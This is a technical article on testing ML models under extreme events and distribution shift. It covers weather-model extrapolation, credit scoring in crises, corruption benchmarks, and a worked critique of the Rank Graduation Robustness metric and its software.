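Above 8% unemployment, the tree's output stays constant, so its error grows with every further point if defaults keep rising with unemployment. The linear model is accurate only if the old trend continues. The training data can't show which model is more accurate in this range.

Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, so their predictions also become constant outside the training range. A neural network's predictions follow a straight line there, as *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) notes. In a ReLU network, this happens because each ReLU eventually stays either on or off as the input moves further from the training data. The slope of the line depends on what the network learned near the edge of that data, where it had few examples. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) calls the predictions of such flexible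 models arbitrary wherever data are missing, because the models are built on almost no assumptions about the process that produced the data.

In *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), the test data included the most stressful day in the dataset, when one input reached 15.3, compared with a training maximum of 7.5. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method that did best on some other targets, had an R² of −12.46 on one target and −113.44 on another. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.) The paper recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely. A single day in one dataset is weak evidence for that advice, since extrapolating in a straight line can also produce large errors.

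Some models can at least indicate that an input is outside their training range. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes a decision tree whose predictions outside the training data shift gradually to those of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose stated uncertainty grows with distance from the data. An evaluator doesn't need to know the right answers to check that the uncertainty grows.

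### Graded corruptions

ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark, applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to photographs at graded strengths. These make the inputs unusual without changing what the photographs show, so the original label remains the reference output. For example, a photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog" after fog is added.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a later benchmark, tests models that answer questions about images. It applies 42 corruptions at three strengths each, plus seven changes that have no strength levels, such as flipping the image, for 133 settings in all. How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. On a set of mostly visual questions, a mild "glass" blur lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The largest drops,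 of up to 34 points, came from resampling the image or distorting its geometry.

Models can answer some questions without seeing the image, so Saxena and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy by the accuracy that the image adds. For the model Qwen3-VL-4B, the worst drop on the visual questions was 26.3 points, or 55% of the 48.2 points that the image adds. On a set of exam-style questions, the worst drop was only 7.4 points, but the image adds just 7.1, so the model did slightly worse than with no image. This second result is uncertain because it is based on only 532 questions, and on average the corruptions slightly raised the model's accuracy on them.

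Accuracy gains on corrupted inputs can be misleading. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five strengths. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones, while the probabilities behind the answers became less reliable. Counting the answers that changed in each direction is useful alongside the net change in accuracy.

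### Historical and hypothetical scenarios

A historical stress scenario tests a model on data from a past crisis. The evaluator builds the model on data from before the crisis, runs it on the crisis data, and compares the outputs with what happened. The test preserves how the inputs moved together, and the outcomes are known. But there are few past crises, and the next one may be different.

In a hypothetical scenario, the evaluator invents the event, as banks do in the stress tests their supervisors require. A lender might set unemployment at 12% and lower incomes and savings to match, since changing unemployment alone would describe a recession in which incomes and savings don't fall. Nobody knows the true outcome of an invented event, so the evaluator can check only weaker properties, such as whether predicted defaults rise and stay within plausible limits.

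Researchers can also use a search to construct an extreme scenario. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would turn Fiona into a storm like Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm follows a track similar to Sandy's, but its central pressure is more than 20 hPa lower, which generally means a stronger storm. The method resembles a gradient attack, except that it searches for a dangerous storm instead of a wrong label. The weather model may be unreliable for extreme storms, so the altered storm may not be realistic.

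### Holding out the most extreme events

An evaluator can also create "unprecedented" events by removing the strongest ones from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the AI weather model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They deleted every training sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed almost all cyclones in the three strongest categories (3 to 5). For a control version of the model, they deleted the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

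All versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather. The control version forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, so the smaller training set was not a problem in itself. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa, although the pressure in all of these storms fell below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken, and a forecaster would have had no warning that the prediction was wrong.

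The results were better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. The model then predicted that storms there would intensify, often forecasting pressures well below 970 hPa. It had apparently learned from strong storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure had not helped, probably because different physical processes drive them.

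"Outside the training range" is harder to define when an event is unprecedented in one region but not in others. In April 2024 a storm brought the Dubai area 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, when the most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, stayed below 33 mm. The training data contained similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The study found evidence that the models had learned from those storms, and none that they had extrapolated from weaker ones. Retraining the models without the similar storms would be the decisive test, but it was too expensive.

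Simulations can supply more extremes that a model hasn't seen than the historical record does. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) sets aside 660 years of a 1,000-year climate simulation and trains a model on a random 36-year stretch of the rest. It compares the heat extremes the model generates with those in the withheld years, and repeats this for six different stretches. The results apply to real extremes only as far as the simulation is realistic.

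### The smallest shift that breaks a limit

An evaluator can also start from a performance limit and calculate how much the population would have to change for the model to reach it. Suppose a credit scorer is wrong about 2% of applicants with permanent jobs and 10% of those with temporary jobs. If a quarter of applicants have temporary jobs, the overall error rate is 4%. It reaches a limit of 6% if half of applicants have temporary jobs. The lender can then check whether past recessions changed the mix of applicants that much.

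A second scorer with error rates of 3.5% on the first group and 5.5% on the second also has an overall error rate of 4%, but no mix of the two groups can raise that rate to 6%. The overall error rate doesn't show that the second scorer is more robust to this shift.

The evaluator has to restrict which shifts count. If any reweighting of the test applicants is allowed, the smallest harmful shift gives more weight to the applicants that the model gets wrong. Both scorers then break the limit when 2% of the total weight moves from right answers to wrong ones, so the measure adds no information beyond the error rate. It does add information if only the weights of named groups, such as the two types of job, can change.

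Reweighting also can't produce inputs that the test set lacks, and it assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. In a recession, temporary workers may default more often than before even if their application figures are unchanged. After performance has dropped, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits the drop into parts due to a different mix of familiar inputs, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and inputs that were rare or absent in training.

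*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes how lenders periodically test whether applicants' characteristics still have the same distribution as when they fitted their models. These tests detect changes in the mix of applicants, but they can't detect when similar applicants start to default more often.

### Extreme value theory

Suppose a forecasting model's largest error on 10,000 test inputs is 14, and an error above 15 would be dangerous. The rule of three gives only an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300 for the probability of such an error. Extreme value theory gives an estimate, by extending the pattern of the largest observed errors. Its peaks-over-threshold method uses the formula

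P(X > x) ≈ P(X > u) × (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here X is the size of the error, u is a high threshold, σ sets the scale of the excesses over u, and γ determines how heavy the tail is. If γ is 0, the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). If γ is negative, errors have an upper limit. Engelke and colleagues explain that this approximation holds for most well-known distributions once u is high enough.

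1. Choose a threshold, say u = 5, and suppose that 200 of the 10,000 errors exceed it, so P(X > 5) is about 0.02.
2. Fit σ and γ to those 200 errors. Suppose the fit gives σ = 1 and γ = 0.2.
3. Put x = 15 into the formula. The result is 0.02 × (1 + 0.2 × 10)^(−5) = 0.02 / 243, or about 1 in 12,000.

The estimate is very sensitive to γ. With σ still at 1, it is 1 in 51,000 for γ = 0.1 and 1 in 5,100 for γ = 0.3. A fit to 200 independent errors typically has a standard error of about 0.08 in γ, so values near 0.1 or 0.3 are quite plausible. A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer errors to fit.

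Extreme value theory also assumes that errors larger than those in the test arise in the same way. A tree model's predictions stay constant beyond its training range, which causes a new kind of error that doesn't appear in a test set from normal years. The method is therefore better suited to rare events from the same distribution as the test data than to cases where the distribution has changed.

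These tail formulas can also improve the model itself. *Progression* (2024) keeps a random forest's predictions for inputs inside the training range and replaces its flat predictions outside that range with a curve based on the formulas.

### Weather models and broken records

Weather forecasting provides the most evidence about how AI models handle extremes, because some places break records every year and forecasts can soon be checked against measurements. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected cases from 2020 in which temperature or wind speed on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. It found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting neighbouring points in the same heatwave separately.

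The study compared three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were mostly better on average weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

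Two studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. The AI models in the comparison issue a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with mean 38°C and standard deviation 2°C, and therefore forecasts 38°C. If the record is 40°C, the temperature on days that break it averages 41.1°C, so the forecast is on average 3.1°C too low. On days above 42°C, it is on average 4.7°C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecaster is perfect. HRES is a single simulated run rather than an average, so its forecasts of extremes aren't limited in the same way.

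Averaging also smooths out peaks. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) gives this as the main reason single-forecast AI models generally correctly predicted fewer heat extremes 10 to 15 days ahead than ECMWF's physics model, despite beating physics models on several standard measures.

Selecting events by their outcome can distort a comparison, so Zhang and colleagues repeated part of theirs on cases where both forecasts passed the record. HRES still did better. But the result also depends on which dataset the forecasts are judged against. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2020 forecasts at a lead time of two days. On heat and cold records, all three AI models beat HRES when judged against ERA5, the historical dataset they were trained on, but HRES beat all three when judged against ECMWF's operational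 data. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the averaging problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. The table shows the results for heat records in 2022. The Brier score measures the squared error of the forecast probabilities.

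| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble, 3 days ahead | Observed records divided by forecast records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The corrected physics ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models did, but it also forecast too many. A model that forecast extremes all the time would score well on a test that counted only missed records.

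Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on thresholds well beyond the old records, using a score that covers both missed records and false alarms. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble at the record itself, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it (based on how much the yearly extreme for that place and month normally varies). However, only 28 data points passed the further threshold, and the gain there came mainly from fewer false alarms. On those 28 points, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. The results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model scored 29% worse than the physics ensemble even at the record itself.

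There is now good evidence that AI ensembles forecast local heat records better than the raw physics ensemble, though most of it comes from one year. This evidence doesn't show that AI ensembles can extrapolate beyond everything in their training data, because a record in one place may be ordinary weather in another.

Some apparent failures to extrapolate occur because the training data are too coarse to contain the extremes. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, located cyclones better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 but underestimated their peak winds, which are missing from the usual training data. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, added records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to a model's training data. For storms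 in 2023 and 2024, its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the physics ensemble. It also predicted intensity better than a specialised regional physics model.

### Credit and other models in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic changed people's behaviour within weeks. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) describes a model that predicted whether airline passengers would buy extras. Its performance dropped from 75% in training to 50% in testing, while the distribution of one of its inputs changed.

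The pandemic was a surprisingly mild test for credit models. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) developed models on loans from 2015 and 2016 and tested them on loans from 2020 and 2021, when default rates stayed flat. Adding features that account for the state of the economy raised AUROC by only about 0.005, which was a quarter to a third of the gain in the 2007–2009 crisis and no more than the gain in normal times. A model that had learned from 2008 data to predict a wave of defaults would have overestimated defaults in 2020.

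*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) found that from February 2020, changes in outcomes and in their relationship to the inputs made up a larger share of the total shift in Brazilian credit data, while changes in the applicants' characteristics alone made up a smaller share. The paper speculates that relief for borrowers from banks and credit bureaus caused this.

Some models performed well during the pandemic, though not always because they were robust. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that machine learning models for Chinese credit spreads beat a traditional rating model from 2020 to 2022. Their rolling six-month training window soon included pandemic data. This is good evidence for frequent retraining but weak evidence about how a fixed model would perform in the first shock. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), a model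 that predicts hospital infections did slightly better during the pandemic than before. The paper suggests that extra precautions made the task easier by preventing some of the infections that are hardest to predict.

### AI control of a power grid

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested an AI agent that reroutes power to prevent overloads in a small simulated grid. The agent could act every five minutes, in 35 runs of up to 28 days. They altered the measurements the agent received, but not the grid itself.

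Random faults set a measurement to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. Unless a new fault arose at every step, the agent mostly kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time (how long the grid ran before it failed). It did as well against a gradient-based attack that changed measurements by up to 10%. Against an attacker that had learned when and where to attack, reward and survival time both fell below 30% of normal. That attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, so it may have succeeded as much because it could make larger changes as because it timed them better.

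Tjhay and colleagues also measured recovery, which matters after an extreme event. They compared the agent's reward with and without the perturbations, and recorded how long the reward took to reach its lowest point and then to recover. In one example under the gradient-based attack, the reward fell for about 16 hours and recovered over the next nine.

These tests cover faulty data, not extreme weather. A storm that brings down power lines changes the grid itself, and therefore changes the right action. One of the study's measures counts how often a perturbation changes the agent's action, which would penalise a correct response to a storm. Survival time would still be a fair measure, because it depends on whether the grid keeps running.

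## Scores that compare outputs before and after a perturbation

Counting how often a perturbation changes the agent's action, as in the power-grid study, requires only the outputs for the original and perturbed inputs. Several other scores use the same two sets of outputs. None of these scores requires the correct answers, which makes them easy to compute, but they measure only output stability, so even a correct change of decision counts as damage.

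The scores can give completely different results for the same perturbation. Suppose a model gives four loan applicants default probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and one of the four later defaults, so the observed mean is 0.25. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability is above a fixed limit. The table shows the effect of swapping the middle two predictions, swapping the highest and lowest, and adding 0.5 to every prediction.

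| Perturbed predictions | Decisions changed, limit 0.5 | Decisions changed, limit 0.25 | Mean squared change | R² score | RGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 0.045 | −2.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 0.25 | −19 | 1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the last perturbation turns every approval into a refusal, yet gets a perfect Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR) score. The second perturbation changes no decisions at that cutoff but gets an RGR of 0.1.

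### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose decision changes. It is the easiest of these scores to explain to a lender, but it depends heavily on the decision limit. At a limit of 0.25 it is the same for all three perturbations, and at 0.5 it is zero for the first two. A change in output that doesn't cross the limit has no effect on it.

A flip rate doesn't show whether the flips did harm. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate elements on a computer screen. Changing the visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%), 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so the net change in accuracy was not statistically significant. Another perturbation flipped almost the same number, 726, but mostly from right to wrong.

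Some flips are desirable. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) plots the flip rate against the strength of the perturbation. The rate should be low for paraphrases, which give a language model no reason to change its answer, and high for changes that substantially interfere with the reasoning.

"Flip rate" can also refer to a different test. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), the input stays the same and the developer refits the model several times. A patient's flip rate is the share of pairs of refitted models that disagree. If 7 of 10 models put the patient above the decision threshold, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, which is 47%. The maximum for 10 models is 56%, from a 5–5 split, so a rate near one half means the models disagree nearly as much as they can.

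### The R² score

The mean squared change averages the squares of the differences between the two lists. It registers every movement, but a value of 0.045 is hard to judge without knowing how much the predictions vary in the first place. Babaei and Giudici (2025), in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, therefore divide by that variation:

R² score = 1 − Σ(ŷ − ŷ*)² / Σ(ŷ − ȳ)²

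Here ŷ is an original prediction, ŷ* is the perturbed one and ȳ is the mean of the observed outcomes. For the four applicants, the denominator is 0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.05. Swapping the middle two predictions changes each by 0.1, so the numerator is 0.02 and the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

A score of 1 means that no prediction changed, and a score of 0 means that the perturbation did as much damage as replacing every prediction with the average outcome. The score has no lower limit and can easily be negative even for a moderate perturbation. It resembles the R² of regression but compares the model only with itself, so a model with useless predictions can still get a 1.

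### How RGR works

RGR comes from a group around the statistician Paolo Giudici at the University of Pavia. It measures how well the ranking of a model's predictions survives a perturbation, using curves that economists use to describe inequality. For the swap of the middle two predictions, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Add up the original predictions from lowest to highest, as shares of their total. The running totals are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, which form the Lorenz curve.
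2. Add them up from highest to lowest. The totals 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 form the dual Lorenz curve.
3. Put the applicants in the order of their *perturbed* predictions, and add up their *original* predictions in that order. The totals 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 form the concordance curve.
4. Divide the area between the dual Lorenz and concordance curves by the area between the dual Lorenz and Lorenz curves.

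The gaps in the numerator are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and those in the denominator are 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, so RGR is 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9. If the top and bottom predictions swap places instead, the concordance curve runs through 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, which almost coincides with the dual Lorenz curve, and RGR is 0.1. A complete reversal of the ranking gives 0.

The Pavia group also writes the score as

RGR = 1 − CvM / Gini

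CvM is a Cramér–von Mises distance, here the average gap between the concordance and Lorenz curves. The Gini index, which is the average gap between the dual Lorenz and Lorenz curves, is 0.25 for these predictions. The middle swap gives 1 − 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.9, and the other swap gives 1 − 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.1, as before.

This formula is easy to misapply. Giudici's slides, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give it with the distance between the distributions of the two lists of values. Taken literally, that version gives a perfect score to any swap of predicted values, even a complete reversal, because a swap leaves the set of values unchanged. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues, 2025) makes clear that the distance has to be between the curves.

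Rearranging the sums shows that RGR is a correlation on a different scale:

RGR = (1 + c) / 2

where c is the covariance of the original predictions with their ranks after the perturbation, divided by their covariance with their ranks before it. Statisticians know c as the Gini correlation. It is 1 if the order stays the same, about 0 if the perturbation shuffles the predictions at random, and −1 if it reverses them. *A statistical package for safe artificial intelligence* (2025), also by Babaei and Giudici, calls the group's metrics easy to interpret because they are percentages of full compliance. But a perturbation that destroys the ranking completely still leaves an RGR of about 50%. An RGR of 0.76 sounds like three quarters of full robustness, and it corresponds to a correlation of only 0.52.

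### What a rank score misses

Auricchio and colleagues prove that RGR stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the perturbed predictions. They present this as a useful property, and it is for some uses, such as when a lender has money for exactly 100 loans and picks the 100 safest applicants. Adding 0.5 to everyone's predicted risk doesn't change who gets a loan. But if a lender approves everyone whose predicted risk is below a fixed cutoff, the same shift can change every decision. Since a recession tends to move most applicants' risk in the same direction, RGR is weakest for one of the events that a lender most needs to test.

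Babaei and Giudici acknowledge the problem and give it as a reason for the R² score. They also note that the Lorenz curve assumes non-negative values. A credit scorer's raw scores can be negative, so the evaluator has to convert them into probabilities first.

Brauer and Wüthrich (2025), who work outside Pavia, describe the same limitation in the Gini score, a related measure of whether a model ranks risks correctly. In *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights*, they call the score a purely rank-based statistic that does not assess whether the predicted levels are right.

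Robustness measures also disagree on real predictions. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) compares models' original scores for chest X-rays with scores averaged over nuisance variables, which are features that should not affect the diagnosis. One predictor changed 28.9% of its labels, and its scores moved by 0.235 on average. Another was slightly more stable on both measures, at 27.9% and 0.208, but its rank correlation was lower (0.589 compared with 0.653), so which predictor ranks as more robust depends on the measure.

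### The bank-employee experiment

Babaei and Giudici compared RGR with the R² score on data about a bank's employees. They fitted a linear regression to predict salary growth from features such as education, experience and time at the company. They then applied a tail swap to all the input variables, exchanging the values of the top 5% and bottom 5% of observations. RGR was 0.7621 and the R² score was 0.0389. In a second test, a logistic regression predicted whether an employee's salary had at least doubled. RGR was 0.7892 and the R² score was 0.0593.

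The difference between an RGR of 0.76 and an R² score of 0.04 should worry anyone deciding whether this model is robust. Babaei and Giudici offer two weak explanations: that the low R² score is consistent with the limited sample size, and that RGR is higher because statistics based on ranks are more robust than those based on values.

Sample size has no direct effect on either score. If every employee appeared twice in the data, both sums in the R² score would double and their ratio would stay the same. The curves used to compute RGR would not change either. A small test set makes a score less certain but doesn't systematically lower it.

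A calculation with made-up data confirms this, using a linear model with a single feature whose values are evenly spread. Swapping the top and bottom 5% of values moves a tenth of the predictions by 95% of the predictions' range. RGR is then 0.73 and the R² score is −0.08, whether there are 100 cases or a million. The low score comes from the severity of the perturbation, which gives the people with the least experience the most, and vice versa.

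A small *training* set could still matter, because it might lead a model to rely on accidental patterns. Testing this would require training models on samples of different sizes and applying the same swap to each. The experiment used only one sample, so it provides no evidence for this explanation.

The gap between the two scores is mostly a matter of scale. When evenly spaced predictions merely change places, and their average equals the observed mean, the scores are linked by

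R² score = 4 × RGR − 3

The two swaps in the table fit this formula exactly, since 0.9 becomes 0.6 and 0.1 becomes −2.6. For the salary-growth model, the formula converts an RGR of 0.7621 to 0.048, close to the reported 0.0389, so the two scores indicate nearly the same amount of damage from the swap. For the salary-doubling model, the formula gives 0.157, compared with the reported 0.0593, so the R² score probably reflects some damage that the ranking misses.

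### What a tail swap tests

The Pavia group uses RGR to assess robustness to extreme events and cyber attacks, which it usually simulates with a tail swap. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) defines the swap for each feature as exchanging the observations in its lowest and highest p-quantiles, where p is the severity. Raising p gives a series of increasingly severe tests.

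The swap is a poor model of an extreme event. It uses only values already in the data, so no feature goes beyond its observed range. Each feature also changes separately, which can produce combinations that no real applicant has, such as a very low income with an enormous mortgage. Because as many people move up as down, the average applicant stays the same, unlike in a recession.

The severity of a 5% swap is also hard to interpret. Sokolov and colleagues use German credit data with 20 features. If the features were independent and had no repeated values, a 5% swap would alter at least one feature for 88% of applicants. Severity also depends on the shape of each feature's distribution. In the one-feature example, replacing the evenly spread values with values from a bell-shaped distribution lowers RGR from 0.73 to 0.65 and the R² score from −0.08 to −0.73.

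In that example, every linear model with that feature gets the same scores if its average prediction matches the observed mean, because a steeper slope increases the changes and the spread of the predictions by the same factor. A tail swap therefore can't show which of these models is more sensitive to an error of a given size.

Tabular data can be perturbed more gently. SelfExplainML's documentation page *Robustness* describes adding noise on the quantile scale, so that a value at the 70th percentile might move to the 80th. This keeps values realistic and avoids moving them from one extreme to the other. For a categorical variable, the software redraws each value with a chosen probability, picking categories in proportion to how common they are. The redrawn value may equal the old one, so with categories that make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data and a redraw probability of 0.3, only about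 20% of values change.

### The RGR curve and its software

A single RGR value measures robustness at only one perturbation strength, so the Pavia group plots RGR against strength and summarises the resulting robustness curve by the area under it. The Python package safeai divides the strengths by the largest one tested, so the horizontal axis ends at 1.

If RGR is 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the area is 0.85. An evaluator who stops at 0.1 gets 0.95 for the same model. The starting point also affects the area, because the code in safeai adds up the area only between the smallest and largest strengths tested. If the smallest is a fifth of the largest, a model with a perfect RGR throughout gets 0.8. Two areas are comparable only if the evaluator used the same list of strengths for both, preferably starting at 0.

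The package can also multiply the whole curve by the model's accuracy score on the original data. That score, Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA), uses the same curves to compare predictions with outcomes, and for yes-or-no outcomes it equals AUROC. The aim is presumably to stop an inaccurate model from scoring well just because it is stable. But a model with an RGR of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 then gets 0.63, the same as one with an RGR of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.9. The product also doesn't show how accurate either model is after the perturbation. An evaluator who knows the outcomes can measure that by computing RGA on the perturbed predictions. Because rescaling is optional, anyone publishing an area should state whether it includes this factor.

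The safeai package computes RGR slightly differently from the area formula. It weights each gap between the curves by the size of the original prediction at that point, but divides by the ordinary, unweighted Gini index. For the four applicants, the two swaps give 0.92 and 0.28 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and a complete reversal gives 0.2 instead of 0. Auricchio and colleagues also define a weighted score, but they weight the denominator as well, which gives back the original 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in this example.

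Ties cause a bigger problem, because the package keeps applicants with equal perturbed predictions in the order in which they appear in the file. Suppose a perturbation makes the model predict 0.25 for everyone. The score is 1 if the file lists the applicants from lowest to highest original prediction and 0.2 if it lists them from highest to lowest, although the predictions are equally uninformative in both cases. Decision trees give many people the same prediction, so evaluators testing them should shuffle the rows several times and average the scores.

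RGR is undefined when the original predictions are all equal, because there is no ranking to preserve. The package's curve functions record an undefined score as 0. A scorer that gives everybody the same probability can therefore get the worst possible RGR even with the best possible flip rate, 0%.

### Noise, attacks and altered images

RGR compares two lists and leaves the choice of perturbation open. The safeai package offers Gaussian noise on the features, five attacks including FGSM and PGD, and two kinds of altered images. Its noise has the same standard deviation for every feature, so the evaluator should standardise the features first. Otherwise, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would be negligible for an income in euros and overwhelming for a ratio between 0 and 1.

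Chen, Giudici and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers*, show how much the choice matters. They trained five models to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in MRI images, giving each model the same 512 numbers per image, extracted by a standard neural network. One model passed these numbers through a simulated quantum circuit. The table gives the area under the RGR curve.

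| Model | Gaussian noise on the 512 numbers | FGSM attack on the 512 numbers | Rotated and shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.833 | 0.451 | 0.894 |
| Random forest | 0.889 | not tested | 0.924 |
| Support vector machine | 0.939 | not tested | 0.939 |
| Small neural network | 0.936 | 0.668 | 0.925 |
| Quantum model | 0.941 | 0.696 | 0.916 |

The quantum model ranks first under noise, though its lead over the support vector machine is smaller than the variation between test runs. It ranks fourth when the images are rotated and shifted, which is closer to what happens in a hospital. Chen and colleagues conclude that quantum circuits may make models more stable, but acknowledge that the advantage is clearer when the extracted numbers are perturbed. The last column is therefore stronger evidence about MRI scans than the first.

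The linear model's area drops from 0.83 under noise to 0.45 under attack. A random order would give a higher area than 0.45, so the attack must have partly reversed the ranking at the higher strengths. Noise and attack strengths are on different scales, so the columns don't show how much worse an attack is than noise of the same size.

An RGR measured under attack is also an upper bound at best. FGSM is designed to cause wrong labels, and an attack designed to scramble the ranking might lower RGR further. With HopSkipJump, another of the package's attacks, even the direction of the curve is unclear. Its "strength" is the number of steps in its search for the smallest change that alters the decision, so more steps usually mean a smaller perturbation.

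The score can be uninformative if noise is added to a model's predictions instead of its inputs. Auricchio and colleagues used a linear regression and a neural network to predict environmental, social and governance scores for 1,062 companies. To measure RGR, they compared the original predictions with copies to which they had added random noise, with half the predictions' own standard deviation. They didn't perturb the inputs. For bell-shaped predictions, noise of this size gives an RGR of about 0.95 whatever model produced them. The reported values for the separate scores were between 0.908 and 0.973, which Auricchio and colleagues interpret as good robustness. These values depend on the chosen noise and the distribution of the predictions, and don't show how either model responds to altered inputs.

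Giudici's slides apply RGR to text, using several language-processing models and about 68,000 decisions on consumer claims. One test removes a growing share of the words and the other replaces them. Both change the input itself, but removing every word leaves nothing to base a decision on, so the removal test's scores mean little when almost all the words are gone.

### Tests from outside Pavia

Nearly all the published experiments with RGR have an author from the University of Pavia. Sokolov works in Tallinn and Chen in Singapore, but Giudici co-wrote both papers. AIFIRM's *Notes On XAI And Optimization* (2026), published by an Italian association of financial risk managers, plots RGR curves for a dataset of American mortgage applications. This shows that practitioners have taken up the score, but not that anyone has checked whether it predicts failures in use.

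Other developers have built similar scores, such as the R function *robustness_score*, which adds a small amount of noise to the inputs and returns 1 if the predictions don't change at all. An RGR of 1 means only that the order of the predictions doesn't change, so a model could have a perfect RGR but a poor *robustness_score*.

A useful independent test would be to compute RGR for image classifiers under the same strong attacks that RobustBench uses, and check whether RGR ranks them in the same order as their RobustBench accuracy under those attacks. For lenders, the more relevant test would be whether models with a high RGR before a recession still ranked borrowers correctly during it.

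## Measuring robustness when the output is text

RGR and similar scores compare numbers, but a language model produces text. Suppose the lender sets up a chatbot, and a customer asks whether self-employed people can get a loan. The relevant perturbations are now rewordings, typing errors, added context and hostile instructions. There is no obvious distance between two questions, so evaluators usually restrict the kind of edit instead of its size, and check that the edit doesn't change which answer is correct.

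Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones, so a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. A judge, either a person or another model, has to decide whether the answers differ in substance, because two answers with almost no words in common can mean the same thing, and adding a single "not" can reverse an answer's meaning.

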